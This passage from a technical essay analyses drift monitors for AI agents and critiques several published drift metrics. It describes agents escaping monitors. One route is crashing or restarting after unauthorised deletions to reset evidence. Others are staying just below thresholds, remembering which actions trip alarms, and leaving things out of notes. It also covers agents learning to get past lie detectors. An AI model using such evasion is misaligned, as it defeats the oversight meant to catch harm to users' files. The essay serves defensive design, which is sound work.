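The agent may also be able to cause a reset, for example by crashing, filling up its memory or asking an administrator to restart it. Whether it gains anything from this depends on what the reset changes.

If a restart sets the evidence M back to 1, the agent can escape detection. In the earlier example with a potential of 0.1 and a bet of 9, one unauthorised deletion multiplies M by about 10, and an alarm requires M to reach 20. An agent that deletes a file every ten steps and crashes after each deletion would never trigger the alarm. It would cause 1,000 harms in 10,000 steps, while the harm condition allows an expected total of 10.1. If the monitor carried M over between restarts, the second deletion would raise it to about 92 and trigger the alarm.

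A restart may also benefit the agent by restoring standard permissions. If each restart raises the potential by 0.4, an agent that restarts every ten steps adds 0.04 per step to the bound on average harm. The agent then controls the number of resets N, so the bound is of little use unless something else limits N.

The developers should therefore exempt a reset from the drift condition only if the agent cannot influence its timing, as with a fixed release schedule. If the agent may have caused a restart, they can treat it as an ordinary step, so that the monitor bets as usual and any rise in the potential counts against the agent. They can also have the fallback take over after, say, the third unplanned restart in a day and stay in control until a person has found the cause.

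Training can teach an agent to exploit restarts even if the agent never plans to. In the earlier example, the penalty for alarms made a destructive shortcut earn less than the 0.6 earned by careful work. But if a crash always erased the evidence before the alarm, and the agent kept its reward for the finished job, the shortcut would earn 1. Runs that happened to crash at the right moment would then score highest, and training would make such crashes more common.

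Penalising every restart would discourage the agent from restarting to erase the monitor's evidence, but the agent might then also avoid restarts that fix a problem, such as one that withdraws its deletion rights. Carrying the evidence over after a restart removes the incentive to erase it without penalising useful restarts.

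## Potentials for language-model agents

So far the file agent's potential has been an invented score. If the agent runs on a language model, its developers have to calculate a real one. Its full state includes the transcript of everything it has read and written, its notes, its tools and permissions, the files around it, and the billions of weights that change with each retraining. One can calculate endless numbers from all this, so any proposed potential should face three questions:

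- **Is it high whenever the agent is close to harm?** If not, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a high number, which may have little to do with the chance of harm.
- **Is there a reason for the drift condition to hold?** A filter or a proof about the training method would be a reason, but a steady record so far is not.
- **Can the agent change the number without changing the risk?** If so, training may teach it to.

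Baheri and Wei's filter for tool-using agents does well on the first two within its sandbox, because its engineers listed the routes to harm and calculated the worst case. Most other proposals for language models start from a general mathematical form or from a measure of how much an agent's behaviour has changed.

*Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) represents each of several AI agents as a vector and measures the group's risk by V, half the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. V has the standard properties of a Lyapunov function, such as being zero only at the origin and growing without limit away from it. But it has these properties whatever the vectors represent, so it need not reflect how much harm the agents could do. For example, an agent at (3, 4) and an agent at (5, 0) both score 12.5, even if only one of them can delete an archive. V also has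 no upper bound, but that is easy to fix by using V/(1 + V), which always lies between 0 and 1 and does not rise on average if V does not. This change would still not connect the measure to harm.

*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) instead estimates a potential from the moves an agent makes. It looks for the ordering of states that the agent's moves violate least, on the theory that agents tend to move to states they rate as better. If the potential is defined to decrease along the agent's usual moves, it will tend to fall because it was fitted to those moves. A file agent that tends to collect deletion rights would then have a low potential when it holds them. The method could help developers find out what an agent tends to do, but they would still have to decide which states are dangerous.

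### Distance from earlier behaviour

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index for systems that improve themselves. It compares a model's current answer with its first one and adds up four differences:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × structure + 0.29 × distribution.

The difference in meaning is calculated from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The difference in structure covers features such as length and lists, and the difference in distribution is between a collection of recent answers and the original ones. The researchers learned the weights from examples that people had labelled as drifting or not, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44.

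The index was tested on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with 63 tasks of each of three types. In each cycle, the model answered a task, a program scored the answer partly against a reference solution, and the model was prompted to improve. The "self-improvement" therefore came from new prompts rather than retraining.

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Average index | Broken constraints |
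|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The average index stayed below the threshold even on the tasks where the model broke constraints 170 times, 91 of them by making things up. The index measures difference from the first answer rather than harm. If the file agent deletes the wrong folder, its command may differ from the right one by a single word, which gives an index of about 0.01. If it starts writing its harmless reports as tables in another language, the index could easily pass 0.44. A change in meaning alone can never trigger the alarm, since even a complete reversal adds only 0.38, although a lasting reversal would probably also raise the distribution term.

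The index also starts at 0, because the first answer can only be compared with itself. Under a drift condition with zero slack, it would have to stay at 0, so the model could never change its answer. In the experiments, the index rose early and levelled off within three to five cycles, at about 0.35 for programming and mathematics. Even if it never rose on average after that, Ville's inequality would only guarantee that the chance of reaching 0.44 is at most 0.35/0.44, or about 80%.

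Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much the safeguards achieved. They also report conflicting figures, giving the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the size of the calibration set as both six tasks and 18. They acknowledge that the index measures distance from a baseline, so it can miss a problem that was present from the start. The constraint checks are closer to what a drift monitor needs. A check for unauthorised deletions could supply the harm signal c whether or not the agent's vocabulary changed.

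*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a similar measure for groups of language-model agents that work together. Its Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, including the similarity of answers, the order in which agents use their tools, how often they agree, and how often a person has to step in. The index compares these with the first 20 interactions, and 1 means perfect stability, so one minus the index could serve as a potential. However, human intervention counts for only about 7% of the total. If people had to correct every action while every other measure stayed at 1, the index would be 0.93, far above the alarm level of 0.75.

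Rath reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, noticeable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how often deployed agents drift.

In the simulation, the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 later. Even the slower rate requires a slack of 0.0016 per interaction. With a starting potential of 0.06 and an alarm level of 0.25, the upper bound on the probability of an alarm reaches 100% after about 120 interactions.

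The paper's most plausible part is its explanation of how agents could drift while their weights stay the same. Old and irrelevant text builds up in the transcript, and the agent's own outputs become its later inputs, so one long-winded answer can lead to another. The most effective single remedy in Rath's simulations was showing the agent examples of its early behaviour, which reduced drift by 70.4%. But the index measures drift against that same early period, so imitating that period raises the score whether or not it makes the agent safer.

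### RiskGate's Viability Index

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, present RiskGate, a program that watches an agent's decisions and can block them. Its Viability Index runs from −1 to 1 and combines three limits: how far the agent's pattern of actions may shift, how differently it may treat groups of customers, and how unstable RiskGate's own settings may become. For each limit the program calculates the fraction d still unused, so d is 1 when nothing has been used and 0 when the limit is reached. The index is

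VI = 0.5 × d(shift) + 0.3 × d(fairness) + 0.2 × d(stability).

Taking Φ = (1 − VI)/2 turns this into a potential between 0 and 1. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested RiskGate quantitatively, but they work through two examples with assumed numbers. In one, a fraudster splits $24,000 into five transfers of $4,800, each just below the $5,000 threshold that requires a second person's approval. In the other, an agent that screens loan applications gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group, until the gap exceeds the limit of 25 percentage points.

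| Moment | VI | Φ = (1 − VI)/2 | Sum of the used fractions, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fraud | 0.913 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| After four of the five transfers | about 0.913 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| After 300 loan applications | 0.760 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| After 500 applications, with no intervention | 0.634 | 0.18 | 1 |

The index hardly changes during the fraud. A separate rule that checks sequences of transfers blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has already been transferred. In the loan example, the index is still well above zero when the agent has broken the fairness limit, because the index averages three limits and the agent is well within the other two.

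The agent can break the stability limit while the other two are untouched, which gives a potential of only 0.1. With a start at 0.0435, Ville's inequality therefore bounds the risk at 0.0435/0.1, or 43.5%. Treating an index of 0, or Φ = 0.5, as the unsafe level would give 8.7%, which is too low because it misses such cases. The unweighted sum of the used fractions, shown in the last column, works better. It is at least 1 whenever the agent has broken any limit, and if none of the three fractions rises on average, neither does their sum. The chance of ever breaking a limit is then at most 31%. Neither potential would help with the fraud, which breaks none of the three limits.

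The paper gives little reason to expect that the fractions won't rise. RiskGate may only tighten its thresholds or stop the agent, and Marín and Chaudhary prove that it always has a permitted option. But this is true of any system with an off switch, since stopping is always permitted. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that staying within the limits without stopping would need a further condition, roughly that RiskGate can tighten faster than the agent drifts, and they leave this for later work. Tightening a threshold also changes the score even when the agent does nothing new. For example, if the agent's pattern has shifted by 0.02, lowering the threshold from 0.085 to 0.04 reduces the unused fraction from 76% to 50%.

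RiskGate also extrapolates the index to predict when it will reach zero. After 300 loan applications, it predicted that this would take another 1,219 operations, but the agent would break the fairness limit after about 181. Marín and Chaudhary call such forecasts conservative, but overestimating the remaining time is the more dangerous error. They rely on separate checks of each limit to catch the problem sooner, and one of these checks does so in the example.

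An adversary who knows the thresholds could stay just below them, as the paper concedes. RiskGate sorts tool calls by tool name and customer type, so it does not detect a change in who receives a payment. Similarly, the file agent could switch from deleting ten temporary files a day to deleting ten unprotected contracts a day without changing its pattern of tool calls.

### Treating the model as a disturbance

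When engineers put language models in charge of physical systems, they often calculate the potential from the machine's state rather than from the model itself, and treat the model's mistakes as disturbances, like gusts of wind. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this work and recommends using the language model as a supervisor that chooses targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller reacts within milliseconds.

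Du and Chan propose what they call "a design template, not a theorem". They write the model's choice as the ideal choice plus an error, and assume that the error rarely exceeds some size. They also assume that the fast controller is *input-to-state stable*, meaning that the effect of the starting position fades and the system then stays within a distance of its target that depends on the largest disturbance. If a small error in the model's choice also causes only a small change in the controller's action, the whole system stays within a limit that grows with the error.

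A server room shows how it can work. The ideal temperature is 20 degrees, the language model sets the thermostat, and each minute the room closes a tenth of the gap to the setting. The thermostat's software accepts only settings from 18 to 24 degrees, so the model can be wrong by at most 4. If Φ is the room's distance from 20 degrees, then

Φₜ₊₁ ≤ 0.9Φₜ + 0.1 × 4.

A room that starts at 30 degrees is within 4.8 degrees of the ideal after 20 minutes and within 4 degrees in the long run. The bound comes from the thermostat's software, so it holds however often developers retrain the language model.

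Without such a restriction, the bound is much less credible. Du and Chan write that the error of a language model "is neither small nor well-characterized" and that nobody can yet bound it reliably, partly because models sound just as confident when they are wrong. They find almost no stability proofs for control systems that include a language model, and the guarantees they do find get weaker as the model controls the machine more directly. LLM4PLC writes code for industrial controllers, which conventional tools verify before anyone uses it. SayCan proposes steps for a robot, and a learned estimate of what the robot can do rules out the infeasible ones. RT-2 issues movement commands directly and has essentially no formal guarantee.

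The file agent resembles RT-2 more than the thermostat. Its output is a command, and deleting the archive can't usefully be treated as a small deviation from deleting a temporary folder. A filter can still restrict the agent to a set of commands, but then the developers have to show that every command in the set is acceptable.

They could also try to limit how *often* the model makes a serious mistake. The usual stability bound is of little use here because it depends on the largest disturbance so far. If one call in 1,000 goes badly wrong, independently of the others, at least one of 10,000 calls almost certainly will. A bounded potential works better because these mistakes only add to the slack, like the simulator errors discussed earlier. At this rate they add at most 0.002 per step, which raises the earlier bound for 10,000 steps from 11 expected harms to 31.

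This requires the rate of one in 1,000 to hold whatever has happened before, including after a retraining or during an attack. Du and Chan consider *conformal prediction* the most direct route to such a rate. It uses past examples to calibrate how uncertain a model is, and lets the model ask for help when it is unsure. But past examples are a poor guide if the model or its users change. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that AI alignment needs formal control theory, and that a guarantee about a model's outputs must cover both their randomness and the errors that noisy training leaves in the weights. Calibrating the file agent once before release is therefore not enough.

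### When the metrics stay the same

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's *alignment drift hypothesis* is that repeatedly modifying an AI system while judging it by fixed, unreliable metrics leads to misalignment. A potential is one such metric when developers use it to choose between versions.

Suppose that at every retraining the developers choose the most useful version that does not raise the observed potential. They will tend to choose versions that are more useful because they take risks the potential does not measure. Each choice adds 0.02 to the amount by which the potential understates the danger. The observed potential starts at 0.02 and never rises, so the monitor detects no problem. But with L = 1, the true upper bound on the chance of losing the archive is 3.3% after 20 retrainings, 10% after 40 and 100% after 49.

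The errors have this effect because they all go in the same direction. If each retraining were equally likely to add or subtract 0.02, the total error after 49 retrainings would typically be about 0.14, and the limit would still be only 2.3%. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether selection favours errors that hide risk. In many runs of the experiments described earlier, selection did favour them, and language models learned to get past a lie detector or a cheating monitor. But training rewarded those models directly for evasion, and choosing between a few finished versions puts much less pressure on the metric. Selection could even reduce the risk if the safest way of working were also the most useful.

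The potential also doesn't have to stay fixed, since developers can improve their metrics when they discover a failure. Replacing the old potential can erase warnings that it still gives, so adding a new potential to it is safer. If neither rises on average, their sum doesn't either, and the sum is high wherever one of them is high. The limit is weaker, though, because the starting values add up. If the old potential starts at 0.02 and the new one at 0.03, the limit is 5%. This method works only for failures that somebody has noticed. The drift in the example does not show up in the observed potential, so the developers would need audits or reports of lost files to find it.

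### Goals that change after release

Continual learning may change an agent's goals as well as its skill. Before release, developers can choose training tasks that encourage good behaviour and remove those that reward cheating, but after release the agent learns from whatever work it receives. An agent that manages files and earns approval by freeing up disk space may come to treat deletion as a goal in itself.

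Reflection could have a similar effect. An agent that is repeatedly asked to tidy folders might conclude that unused files should not exist, and start applying this principle where nobody asked it to. Without lasting memory, the conclusion would disappear at the end of the session. An agent that keeps notes or updates its weights can carry the conclusion into the next task, and if many copies share the same memory, one copy's conclusion can reach all of them. Goals that motivate an agent to influence later copies would be especially likely to spread.

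These arguments are about what could happen and give no rate for calculating a slack. Much depends on how the agent learns. Short plain-language notes, for example, are easier to inspect and delete than changes to the weights.

A potential based on permissions and backups has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of the agent's goals. Deletion rights over unprotected files are dangerous whether the agent's goal is to please its users or to delete their files. New goals can still make the drift condition fail, for example by making the agent request those rights more often, and can lead it to routes that nobody listed. Tests before release are unlikely to reveal these problems, since evaluators would have to recreate months of accumulated memories. If the agent can remember which actions set off the monitor, it can learn to avoid the alarms, so developers should keep the monitor's verdicts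 out of its memory.

Continual learning could also make agents safer. If developers discover that an agent misunderstands a type of request, they can correct it within hours instead of waiting for the next release. But methods that teach an agent new skills well may not be equally good at correcting its goals.

The monitor can also read the agent's written memories. The file agent's earlier note about folders called "old" would have given a week's warning of the deletion. Because the agent writes these notes, the monitor should let them raise the potential but never lower it. A reassuring note then has no effect, and the agent can mislead the monitor only by leaving things out.

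An honest agent that remembers its past actions could also give a better account of them. After an alarm, this account could help the developers find the cause, and they could check it against the file system's records before letting the agent resume work.
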